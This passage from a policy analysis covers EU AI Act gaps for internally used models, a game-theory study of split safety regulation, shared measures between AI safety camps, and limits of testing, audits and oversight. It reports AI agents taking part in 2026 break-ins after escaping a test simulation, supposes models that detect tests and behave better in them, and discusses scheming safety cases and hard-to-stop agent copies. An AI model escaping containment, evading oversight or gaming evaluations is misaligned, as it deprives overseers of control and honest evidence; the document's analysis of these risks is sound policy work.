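A better definition of an incident won't help if the Act doesn't apply to the model. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), traces this problem to three definitions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A provider is a company that places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. A model that never leaves its developer therefore seems to have no provider. Article 2 also exempts most testing before release, and models developed and used solely for scientific research.

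These exemptions are reasonable for most research. A university shouldn't have to prepare documents for EU regulators before it trains a model that stays on its own computers. But the exemptions assume that an unreleased model can't hurt outsiders, which the 2026 break-ins disproved.

Lawyers have proposed several ways to apply the Act to such models. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the safety organisation Apollo Research, examines four readings of Article 2 that would cover models that their developer uses only internally, and the objections to them. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because it stays in-house.

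The law firm Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* ("GPAI" means general-purpose AI) explains that a model used only internally is outside the Act if it isn't essential for providing a product or service and doesn't affect individuals' rights. A model that sorts a developer's office supplies could easily meet both conditions, but an agent that writes code for the developer's products would be harder to exempt. LawAI notes that AI already writes most of the code at frontier developers.

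Another argument is that a model intended for the European market would have to comply from the start of its main training run. The Commission considers that a model's life begins then, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), although the Commission might be able to enforce the rules only after the model's launch. This argument wouldn't cover a model that its developer never plans to release.

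The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one that OpenAI said it didn't intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released it on 9 July 2026, while the incident was under way. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brings the incident under the Act, and that OpenAI's report then had to cover the internal model too. The argument is plausible, but if only the internal model had taken part, the same break-in might have fallen outside the reporting duty.

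The EU AI Act's exemption for testing before release doesn't cover "testing in real-world conditions". *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* discusses when hospital trials might count as such testing. The phrase fits a hospital that deliberately tries out software on its wards, but it is much harder to apply to a developer that tried to keep its test inside a simulation and failed.

The Commission has started to test how far its powers reach. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office had judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about the break-ins insufficient, according to Euronews, as cited in Constantin (2026), *'AI must remain under human direction'*. In its first requests, the Office also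 asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of. On 9 October, the Commission's panel of independent experts held a special meeting on loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

The Commission is reportedly preparing formal investigations, which would probably have to deal with the research exemption. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the plans told Bloomberg the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this theory, the company would have broken the law by neglecting its duty to assess systemic risk, and the test would only be evidence of that neglect. The theory is easier to defend if the company has since sold the model than if it never meant to sell it.

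If the Commission's theory fails, a developer could keep its most capable model in-house for years with few duties under the EU's rules on models. This should worry supporters of the narrow definition, because Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls automated AI research one of the most consequential uses of an internal model. If the theory succeeds, ordinary researchers would have little to fear as long as the Commission applies it only to models with systemic risk, since few universities can afford a training run of 10²⁵ operations.

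American states have gone a little further. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act expressly covers development, but according to Huxiu, the main disclosure duties in Illinois and California still begin with deployment.

### The developer and the company that builds on its model

The model's developer and the assistant's maker both affect the safety of the hospital assistant. The developer knows how it trained the model but may know nothing about the hospital. The assistant's maker knows the hospital but usually can't inspect the training data.

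EU law divides their duties in a similar way. The developer must document its model for companies that build on it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The documentation covers the model's capabilities and limitations and how to integrate it into other products, according to Arnold & Porter. Even the duty to reduce systemic risk concerns only large-scale harm, so only the assistant's maker has to meet a safety standard for ordinary clinical errors.

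Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to study what happens when a regulator sets standards for one company or both. Their model has two players. A "generalist" builds a general-purpose AI and a "specialist" adapts it for a particular use, and each tries to maximise its own profit. The simplest version has five steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
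2. The two companies agree on how to share their revenue.
3. The generalist brings the technology to a safety level *g*.
4. The specialist brings it to a final level *s*, which can't be lower than *g*.
5. The product earns revenue in proportion to *s*, and the companies divide it.

Either company can refuse to take part, in which case both earn nothing. Otherwise their profits are:

generalist's profit = δ*rs* − *c*₀*g*²

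specialist's profit = (1 − δ)*rs* − *c*₁(*s* − *g*)²

Here δ is the generalist's share of the revenue, *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the companies' costs. Because the costs are squared, each extra unit of safety costs more than the last.

Suppose *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25 units of safety and the product reaches 0.50. The regulator then requires the specialist to bring the product to 0.49, by itself if necessary. The generalist stops investing, because this saves it 0.0625 in costs and loses it only 0.005 in revenue. The specialist makes the whole safety investment for a tiny profit, and the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

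The table gives the results for other minimum levels, still with an equal split.

| Minimum for generalist | Minimum for specialist | Generalist's contribution | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
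| None | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum for the specialist alone lowers safety when the minimum is below the level the companies would reach without regulation and the generalist earns more by leaving the specialist to do the minimum than by investing as before. In this example, both conditions hold for any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50. A minimum of 0.30 changes nothing, because the generalist would lose more revenue than it saved.

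Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some minimum will backfire however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets some. The larger the generalist's share, the wider the range of minimums that backfire. They also simulated 49,686 games in which the companies could invest in performance as well as safety, and again found that weak rules aimed mainly at the specialist could backfire.

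They favour minimum levels for both companies. In the table's last row, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. The companies needed the law to reach this result, because an informal promise wouldn't have been credible. Once the generalist had invested, the specialist would have profited by doing less than it had agreed to.

The row above it complicates this advice. A minimum of 1.00 for the specialist alone produces the same safety, because the generalist has to contribute enough to keep the specialist in business. However, it leaves the specialist with no profit, which is hard on small firms. In this example, a strict rule for specialists can work by itself, but a weak one can do harm.

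In the model, customers always pay more for a safer product, but patients and job applicants rarely choose the software that affects them. The specialist can't make the technology less safe, whereas real companies sometimes weaken an AI system's safeguards when they adapt it. The model also assumes that the regulator can measure safety exactly and punish every violation, and its profit calculations leave out the people the product injures.

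For the AI safety debate, the game's biggest omission is that it represents every harm, from bias to deception, with a single number. A developer that teaches its AI model to refuse questions about nerve agents has done nothing to prevent dosing errors. EU law can impose duties on both the developer and the assistant's maker, yet set a standard for clinical errors only for the maker. The developer might then neglect those errors, as the generalist does in the game, while meeting all its duties on large-scale harm.

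Laufer and colleagues offer no data on whether companies behave this way, and competition for hospital customers gives developers a reason to keep improving clinical accuracy. After August 2028, when the high-risk rules start to apply to medical devices, researchers could check whether developers cut back their own clinical testing.

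## Which compliance measures do both camps support?

People who disagree about what AI safety means can still want the same law. The fullest statement of such agreement is *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk on 12 November 2025. Three of its authors wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", expect slower change, like the spread of electricity. At a workshop in July 2025, Kapoor, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and one of the *AI 2027* authors spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. Carlini then brought the two groups together.

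### What the joint essay endorses

The table lists every policy the two groups endorse. "Strong AGI" here means AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply.

| What both groups endorse | Their reason | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Research on alignment, and on ways to control AI that work even if alignment fails | Nobody has solved alignment, and tests often miss misaligned behaviour | The *AI 2027* authors expect other controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman, so they consider alignment essential for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it helpful but rely more on other controls |
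| No autonomous AI control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions | An AI that may be misaligned shouldn't have enough power to cause a catastrophe | The *AI 2027* authors might hand over important decisions once AI is rigorously shown to be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to remain a human job |
| Mandatory transparency about frontier developers' safety measures, regular independent audits during and at the end of training, stronger whistleblower protection, legal protection for independent researchers, and detailed reports on why developers believe their systems are safe | These measures help to ensure that companies develop AI safely | Nothing stated |
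| Technical expertise in government, including the ability to evaluate models | Officials need to understand new developments and coordinate defences that AI companies can't provide alone | Nothing stated |
| The spread of AI through the economy, though not as fast as possible | People benefit, learn AI's weaknesses and can build better defences | Nothing stated about this policy, though they disagree about how fast AI will spread |
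| A watch for secret, rapid progress by AI that improves AI, and prompt publication of capability trends, safety methods, incidents and test results | Secrecy would prevent oversight | The *AI 2027* authors expect an explosion of capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and other obstacles to slow it |

The two groups give most of their reasons jointly, so the essay is weaker evidence than it first seems that people with opposed reasons can agree. On audits, for example, neither group explains separately what it hopes an auditor will find. The reasons in the last row are easier to tell apart. Someone who expects an explosion of capabilities wants early warning of it, while someone who doubts it wants evidence that could settle the question.

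The detailed reports resemble safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Neither group specifies what the reports must contain or who could reject them.

### Whom the authors represent

The two groups differ mainly over how fast and how far AI will progress, and their dispute over speculative risk largely follows from this. In November 2025 the three *AI 2027* authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

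The two groups therefore only partly represent the two camps in the safety debate. Narayanan and Kapoor rank entrenched discrimination above catastrophic misalignment, as many supporters of the broad definition would, but none of the essay's policy points mentions discrimination, working conditions or children. The transparency duty covers only developers of frontier AI, so it would give the Lyon firm no new obligations for its hiring program. The two groups agree mainly on what a law on frontier AI should contain.

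### Agreement without shared reasons

Legal scholars call a deal like this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term Cass Sunstein developed in his work on constitutional law. People support the same rule while setting aside their dispute about why it is right. This makes sense when the practical problem is urgent and nobody is likely to settle the dispute soon. Governments with incompatible philosophies adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights this way.

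Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed using such agreements in AI policy. Suppose two researchers want laboratories to check, before publishing a paper, whether it could help criminals. One fears fraud against vulnerable people now, and the other fears the spread of methods for building very dangerous AI later. They can draft the same publication rule without persuading each other.

However, the two camps may disagree once a measure is drafted in detail. Both can support "Developers should act responsibly" because it requires nothing specific. If the law requires developers to pass three named tests before release, people have to choose the tests, and someone worried about bias and someone worried about bioweapons may find that they wanted different laws. Agreeing quickly can also end a debate that would have led both of them to a better policy.

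The joint essay calls for independent auditors but doesn't say who should license or pay them. Critics attacked Anthropic's draft bill on both points.

### The attempt of 2023

The two camps' proposals already overlapped in 2023. In the one-page paper *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works mainly on large-scale risks, backed three ideas that others had proposed to address present harms.

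The first measure was legal liability, which could give people redress for biased decisions and would make developers think about safety before they release a product. The second was scrutiny of how companies build their models, including their training data. This could expose bias and protect artists' copyright, and might stop a model from learning a goal its developer never intended. The third was human oversight, which lets a person overrule a biased decision or switch off a hazardous system.

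On liability and scrutiny, the paper quoted the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's social effects and the power of AI companies. AI Now wanted the law to cover general-purpose AI "throughout the product cycle, not just at the application layer". It also opposed letting developers use a standard disclaimer to shift all responsibility to the companies that build on their models.

These quotations show that AI Now wanted the same measures, but the second set of reasons was the Center for AI Safety's own. One of them was that scrutiny of training data would slow "the dangerous pace of AI capabilities research". An artist who wants payment for her pictures may not care about that pace, and may have no further objection to the training if a company pays her.

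The two camps overlapped in European politics. According to *AI Safety Newsletter 3*, over 50 experts, including the Center for AI Safety's director, signed an open letter asking the EU to cover general-purpose AI in the AI Act and hold developers liable for harm. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models but left compensation for victims to other laws.

### What the surveys show

Surveys of experts support the idea that some measures appeal to both camps, but most of them either sample one camp heavily or address a slightly different question. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked experts what companies trying to build AGI should do. They invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Respondents rated up to 50 practices, and on average 85.2% agreed with each one.

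Seven practices each had 98% agreement, which means all but one person in this small sample agreed. They included outside audits of models, risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, and monitoring of how people use a system. Fewer people agreed with measures that would constrain the race between companies. For example, 16.2% opposed asking laboratories to avoid sudden jumps in capability, and 13.7% opposed the proposed limits on unsafe open-sourcing.

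Schuett and colleagues chose people for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, so the survey mostly shows agreement among people already interested in advanced AI. Its questions were also about what companies should do, not what the law should require. That may help explain why staff at AI companies agreed more strongly (an average of 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2) than academics did (1.16).

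A later survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), included more people from the other side. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked 303 experts to rate 27 measures and received 76 complete replies. About 38% of the respondents specialised in AI safety and 18% (about 14 people) in discrimination and bias. The others worked on democracy, critical infrastructure, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

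Each expert judged whether a measure would reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons and other threats to public health, and harmful bias. The table gives the lowest and highest levels of agreement across the four.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70% | 91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70% | 86% |
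| Whistleblower protection | 66% | 75% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing procedure | 63% | 83% |
| Outside audit of the model before release | 62% | 87% |
| Risk limits set by a third party that would halt development or release | 51% | 78% |

For every risk, including bias, a majority of respondents thought each of these measures would help. Almost two-thirds also put outside audits among their ten preferred measures. Safety cases received less support, and 7% of respondents thought them technically infeasible.

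Uuk and colleagues warn that these percentages don't show support for adopting the measures. They told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator supervised it. An expert could agree that audits work under those conditions and still oppose a law that creates weak ones. Uuk and two coauthors worked for the Future of Life Institute, and only 7.9% of respondents came from industry.

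More recent surveys include less about particular measures. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them see each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts thought 18 of 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments added no new safeguards. With practical safeguards, they still put five risks above 10%. These included dangerous capabilities and weapons, but also inequality and unemployment, which supporters of the narrow definition usually leave to others.

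That result depends on a broad definition of catastrophe, which included either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. A recession could easily exceed that loss. The survey is more useful on who should act. Experts assigned most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and considered users and the public most vulnerable. This supports the demand, made by both AI Now and the Center for AI Safety, that developers shouldn't leave all responsibility to the companies that use their models.

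Government testing also has support outside the two camps. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners for *AI and the Future of National Security*. The practitioners agreed that the US government lacks independent capacity to test AI systems. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey.

Voters also seem to favour oversight. In a poll of 1,007 likely US voters for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, with little difference between parties. Support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how the pollsters described it. People also tend to agree with statements in polls, and few would oppose an off switch if the question didn't mention its cost.

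### The "missing quadrant"

Since the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor have moved further from the usual picture of two camps. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) divides opinion by two questions: whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation and the habits of organisations.

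People who take only the technology seriously expect superintelligence to overcome those obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues put many heads of AI companies in this group, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who want to keep society safe mainly by slowing progress. People who take only the obstacles seriously try to fit AI into existing professions and rules. Kapoor and colleagues take both the technology and the obstacles seriously, a position they consider neglected.

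Their position fits neither definition of AI safety. They want a range of defences, of which alignment is only one. They think the defence governments and companies neglect most is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They also plan to measure how close AI is to improving itself, which matters greatly to supporters of the narrow definition.

The position makes it easier for the two camps to agree on evidence but harder to agree on restrictions. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can buy time, but they object to protecting the status quo for its own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. A drivers' union could reasonably reply that jobs matter as well as road safety.

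In the RAND paper *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) identify two conditions for benefiting from AI. People must keep meaningful control over their lives alongside it, and rival powers must have a security arrangement stable enough to make that possible. Both camps could accept these aims for international strategy, but a company couldn't comply with either until someone turned it into a duty.

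### Shared, contested and one-sided measures

The table sorts the main measures by who has supported or opposed them. A "shared" measure has supporters in both camps, a "one-sided" measure has supporters mainly in one, and a "contested" measure divides at least one camp.

| Measure | People focused on catastrophe | People focused on present or wider harms | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | *AI 2027* authors and the Future of Life Institute want them | Narayanan and Kapoor want them for frontier AI; civil-rights groups want them for decisions about people | Shared |
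| Incident reports | *AI 2027* authors want prompt disclosure | Narayanan and Kapoor want the same | Shared |
| Whistleblower protection | *AI 2027* authors want more | Narayanan and Kapoor want more | Shared |
| Developer liability | Center for AI Safety wants it | AI Now wants it | Shared |
| Human oversight | Center for AI Safety wants it for automated systems | California unions want it for discipline and dismissal | Shared |
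| Licensing of powerful models | Center for AI Policy wants permits | Narayanan and Kapoor oppose limits on who may build models; AI Now has studied drug approval as a comparison | Contested |
| Federal override of state laws | Some would accept it in return for federal safety rules | Unions and children's groups opposed a broad version | Contested |
| Bias audits | Center for AI Policy prefers existing risk guidelines | Civil-rights groups want mandatory audits | One-sided |
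| Limits on training | Future of Life Institute wants limits on access to computing power | Kapoor and colleagues oppose relying mainly on slower progress | One-sided |

Audits and incident reporting have the best-documented support. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking In The Pause* called for mandatory third-party audits and certification of some AI systems. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a proposal for a treaty on advanced AI, backs audits by public bodies and calls incident reporting crucial. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of leading developers. Its contributors came from AI safety organisations, universities, an insurer and a product-testing company.

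The auditors in the joint essay would examine a frontier model, but civil-rights groups want audits of other kinds of systems. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law supported the AI Civil Rights Act, a 2024 Senate bill that would require independent evaluations of algorithms used in decisions about jobs, housing and credit. An audit under that bill would examine our hiring program. The two sides therefore agree on auditing more than on a particular law.

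Both camps support liability in principle, but they don't agree on the standard. In *AI Insight Forum*, Mackenzie Arnold (2023) of the Institute for Law & AI told US senators that liability was a critical tool against both present and future risks. In *AI, Liability, & Copyright*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, asked for strict liability for catastrophic risks, under which a victim needn't prove that the developer was careless. AI Now's quoted objection to disclaimers doesn't require a rule that strict.

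Both camps support human oversight, but they want it applied to different things. Unions have asked for it where AI puts their members most at risk. The California Labor Federation sponsored a 2025 bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, but the governor vetoed it. Supporters of the narrow definition want people to keep control of nuclear weapons and data centres. A legislature could easily enact one of these rules without the other.

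Licensing divides people because it lets an official refuse to allow a system. The Center for AI Policy's model bill of 2024 would have required permits for the most dangerous systems. Thomas Larsen, who founded that group, co-wrote *AI 2027*, but the joint essay doesn't mention permits. Narayanan and Kapoor fear concentrated power, which gives them a reason to oppose permits. Other critics of the industry are more open to approval before sale. The AI Now Institute's *Appendix 3 Comparison of FDA Mechanisms and AI Regulatory Proposals* compares the US system for approving drugs and medical devices with proposed AI rules, though this doesn't mean the institute endorses that system for AI.

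The dispute over federal override involves a third group, people who want AI to develop faster. In *A Coalition For The Future*, Leicht describes a "grand bargain" that attendees discussed at a 2025 conference in Berkeley. Safety advocates would get federal rules for frontier models, and their opponents would get rid of many state laws. Leicht favoured the deal and found that few attendees would have refused it, but reported deep distrust left over from the fight over California's earlier AI safety bill.

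People focused on present harms had good reason to worry about such a deal, because state laws protect many of the people they speak for. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The union federation AFL-CIO and the children's group Common Sense Media opposed it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The FRONTIER Act would be a narrower deal, mainly replacing state laws on frontier AI. That could satisfy a children's group whose state chatbot law survived, but safety advocates would still have to decide whether the federal rules were strong enough to justify giving up California's.

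One camp doesn't always oppose measures that only the other camp wants. The Center for AI Policy accepts that AI discriminates, but thinks proper use of the voluntary risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, would solve much of the problem. It demands new mandatory safety measures only for catastrophic risks. Civil-rights groups want mandatory audits because a rejected applicant can't enforce voluntary guidelines.

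Protection for children is similar. In 2025, Common Sense Media sponsored a California bill to keep minors away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, but the governor vetoed it too. Leicht, who writes mainly about the politics of frontier AI, worried that campaigners would use harm to children to pass laws that solved nothing. A children's group could answer him by proposing a better law, since he was objecting to bad design. Limits on training are harder to agree on because Narayanan and Kapoor object to the restriction itself, not just its design.

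## Does the same compliance measure work for both purposes?

Whether one measure can serve both camps depends on what it measures, what evidence would count, who is competent to judge it, and whether anyone can see a failure in time to act. The table compares a pre-release evaluation of our hiring program with one of a frontier model.

| | Test of a hiring program's selection rates | Test of a frontier model for help with biological weapons |
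|---|---|---|
| **What it measures** | How often applicants from each group pass | Whether the model gives an amateur expert-level help |
| **Evidence that counts** | Records of real applicants | Trials and attacks that testers design |
| **Who can judge it** | Someone who knows basic statistics and the job | Biologists, AI testers and security specialists together |
| **Is failure visible in time?** | Usually, if the employer keeps records | Perhaps only as a near miss |

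### Selection rates

Suppose an American employer tries the program on past applications from 100 women and 100 men, and 30 women and 50 men pass. The selection rates are 30% and 50%, a ratio of 0.6. Under the "four-fifths rule" of the EEOC (1978), the US agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, federal authorities generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. With 50 men passing, at least 40 women would have to pass to reach 0.8.

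The rule has exceptions. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. If 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men passed, the ratio would again be 0.6, but a fair program would produce a gap that large about half the time. With 100 people in each group and the same pass rates, that would happen less than 1% of the time. When the numbers are too small, the authorities may look at results over a longer period or at another employer that used the tool in the same way.

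A low ratio isn't conclusive, because the employer can try to show that the program's scores predict job performance. But an auditor with the applicants' records can calculate the ratio in a few minutes, and a second auditor can check the calculation. The method also applies to software. EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how existing discrimination law may apply to selection tools that use AI.

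People disagree much more about what the ratio means in law. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. According to the Justice Department, employers need only show that a hiring practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. It says challengers must show that the practice directly caused the unequal outcome and identify an equally effective alternative that produces less inequality.

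The EEOC plans to withdraw the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency projected a final decision in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. But the agency can't repeal the Civil Rights Act, so rejected applicants and state authorities can still bring claims. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) therefore warns employers not to treat the DOJ's opinion as permission to stop monitoring their selection tools.

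So everyone can agree that the ratio is 0.6 and still disagree about whether the employer did anything wrong. By contrast, almost nobody thinks a model should help make a biological weapon, but it is very hard to measure how likely a model is to do so.

### Zero failures in 1,000 tests

Suppose a developer has testers try 1,000 times to get a frontier model to help with a weapon, and the model refuses every time. If the true chance of failure on each attempt is *p*, the chance of 1,000 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. When the model passes every test, this upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of tests.

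| Tests with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | About 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | About 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | About 0.0001% | 1 |

An error rate of 0.3% would be excellent for a hiring program, which could wrongly reject 3 applicants in 1,000 and let them appeal. The same rate would be too high if a single failure could start an epidemic. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 99% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, but would fail about 10,000 times in a billion attempts.

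*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) notes that engineers in older industries may aim for at most one unsafe failure in a million operations. A developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure to support that figure by testing alone. The paper contrasts the one-in-a-million target with evaluations of frontier models in which tens of percent of attempts to get round the safeguards succeed. It adds that nobody can say whether such a rate is acceptable without knowing how people will use the model.

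The arithmetic also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Testers can't include a method of attack that nobody has thought of yet. A more serious problem is that a model may detect tests and behave differently in them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but detects every test and never misbehaves in one. After it passed 3 million tests, its failure rate would be at most one in a million according to the table, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem.

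Capability tests are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. In our earlier example, 38% of amateurs passed the laboratory questions, which was direct evidence that the model could help them. With the filters on, just 4% passed, but this showed only that those amateurs mostly failed in the time they had, and a more determined group might do better. Both camps can use evaluation before release, but a good result is much stronger evidence that the hiring program is safe than that the frontier model is.

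### Independent audits

An auditor of the hiring program needs data on applicants and a clear account of how the employer uses the scores. Employers may withhold both, as New York's experience suggests, but the work is routine. An auditor of a frontier model needs access to the model, secure facilities and several kinds of specialist. The auditor also has to find out how the company made its decision, which can be difficult.

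Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that its model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme against its developer, such as stealth and awareness of its own situation. The company's framework says that it releases a model only after assessing its capabilities and finding the result acceptable, and the information sheet for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case. Even so, external reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on the release or had meant it only as research (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026).

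One firm could employ both kinds of auditor, but a single licence for "AI auditors" would be a mistake. Checking selection rates and judging whether a hiring test is valid take different skills from finding hidden capabilities or deception in a model, and an auditor may have only one of these skill sets. Legislators could sensibly apply the same rules on conflicts of interest and access to records to both kinds, but set separate requirements for expertise.

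### Human oversight

A recruiter who can overrule the hiring program has time to think about each applicant, but she may still miss the bias because each rejection can look reasonable on its own. The ratio of 0.6 appears only when someone adds up 200 decisions. Reviewing individual decisions therefore works better for catching obvious mistakes, such as a misread qualification, than for catching discrimination. An employer could test the recruiter's oversight by planting some faulty rankings and counting how many she catches.

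With a frontier agent, the main difficulty is knowing in time that there is a reason to press the off switch. By California's account, nobody at OpenAI knew of one during the attack on Hugging Face. Suitable evidence would include unannounced drills in which staff have to notice an agent's misbehaviour and stop it. Engineers would have to judge the results, because a manager who sees the agent stop once can't tell whether copies of it are still running elsewhere.

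The same product may need different forms of oversight in different settings. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that works in a care home or a factory. In the factory, the people at risk are mainly maintenance staff, who need to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach it. In the care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably. Its makers have to limit how hard it can push, because an off switch would come too late for a resident it had already knocked over.

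### Incident reports

Employers can learn from repeated failures. If the hiring program treats women unfairly at one company, a report can lead others to check their own results, and a court can compensate some of the victims. But someone has to calculate the selection rates first, because this kind of discrimination is harder to notice than an accident.

A report on catastrophic harm is useful only if it comes before the disaster. Google DeepMind's framework proposed, for one level of protection, a safety case that would keep the number of incidents below a set limit. McDermid and colleagues object that any number above zero seems too high for the most severe harms. They suggest counting every triggered safeguard as an incident, since several safeguards would normally have to fail before anyone was hurt.

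Such counts are hard to interpret. If a filter blocks 5,000 requests about pathogens one month and 20,000 the next, more people may be trying to misuse the model, or the developer may have made the filter more sensitive. An expert would have to read a sample of the requests to find out which. Reporting is still one of the easier measures to share, because a single office could receive both kinds of report through one website and pass them to different specialists. But the law would have to specify different events and deadlines for each.

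### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues at the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy call the two approaches downstream and upstream safety. Downstream safety means assessing a finished system in the setting where people will use it. Upstream safety means assessing a general model for capabilities such as helping with cyberattacks or evading human control, before anyone knows all its uses.

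In fault tree analysis, downstream engineers start with a hazard, such as a syringe pump that delivers a drug at the wrong rate, and work back to possible causes, such as a sticking valve. They also work forwards from each part that might fail to its effects on the whole system. They then design the system so that no single failure can cause the hazard, for instance by adding a second sensor. Upstream teams mostly test a model, have experts attack it, and improve it when they find a problem. They also consider a wider range of harms, and their models change much faster.

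The upstream and downstream approaches only partly match the two definitions of AI safety. An upstream team may test for minor misuse, and a downstream engineer at a nuclear plant worries about catastrophe. But supporters of the narrow definition rely heavily on upstream work, while use-based laws mostly require downstream work.

Upstream teams could borrow the idea of common-mode failure, in which several safeguards fail in the same way at the same time. Suppose a model has three safeguards and each fails once in 100 attacks. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attacks. But suppose the safeguards all run on the same underlying model, and one in ten of each one's failures comes from a weakness they share. All three then fail together about once in 1,000 attacks, a thousand times as often.

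McDermid and colleagues are doubtful about "deference", which relies on a trustworthy AI adviser's assessment to argue that a powerful AI is safe. Two models that learned from the same data will probably share limitations, so the adviser may miss the first model's errors. Using an adviser with different training data would reduce the problem, but developers would still have to show that the two models fail independently.

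Downstream engineers could in turn use what upstream teams learn about how general models fail. A common downstream method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), uses prompt words such as "omission", "commission", "too much" and "other than" to help engineers think of ways a system could deviate from what was intended. For our hospital assistant, an omission might be a missing allergy, and a commission might be a drug that nobody prescribed. "Too much" would cover a dose of 50 mg instead of 15 mg, and "other than" would cover a note in the wrong patient's file. If the model's developer has found that the model tends to invent details when a recording is unclear, the assistant's maker knows which of these deviations to test first.

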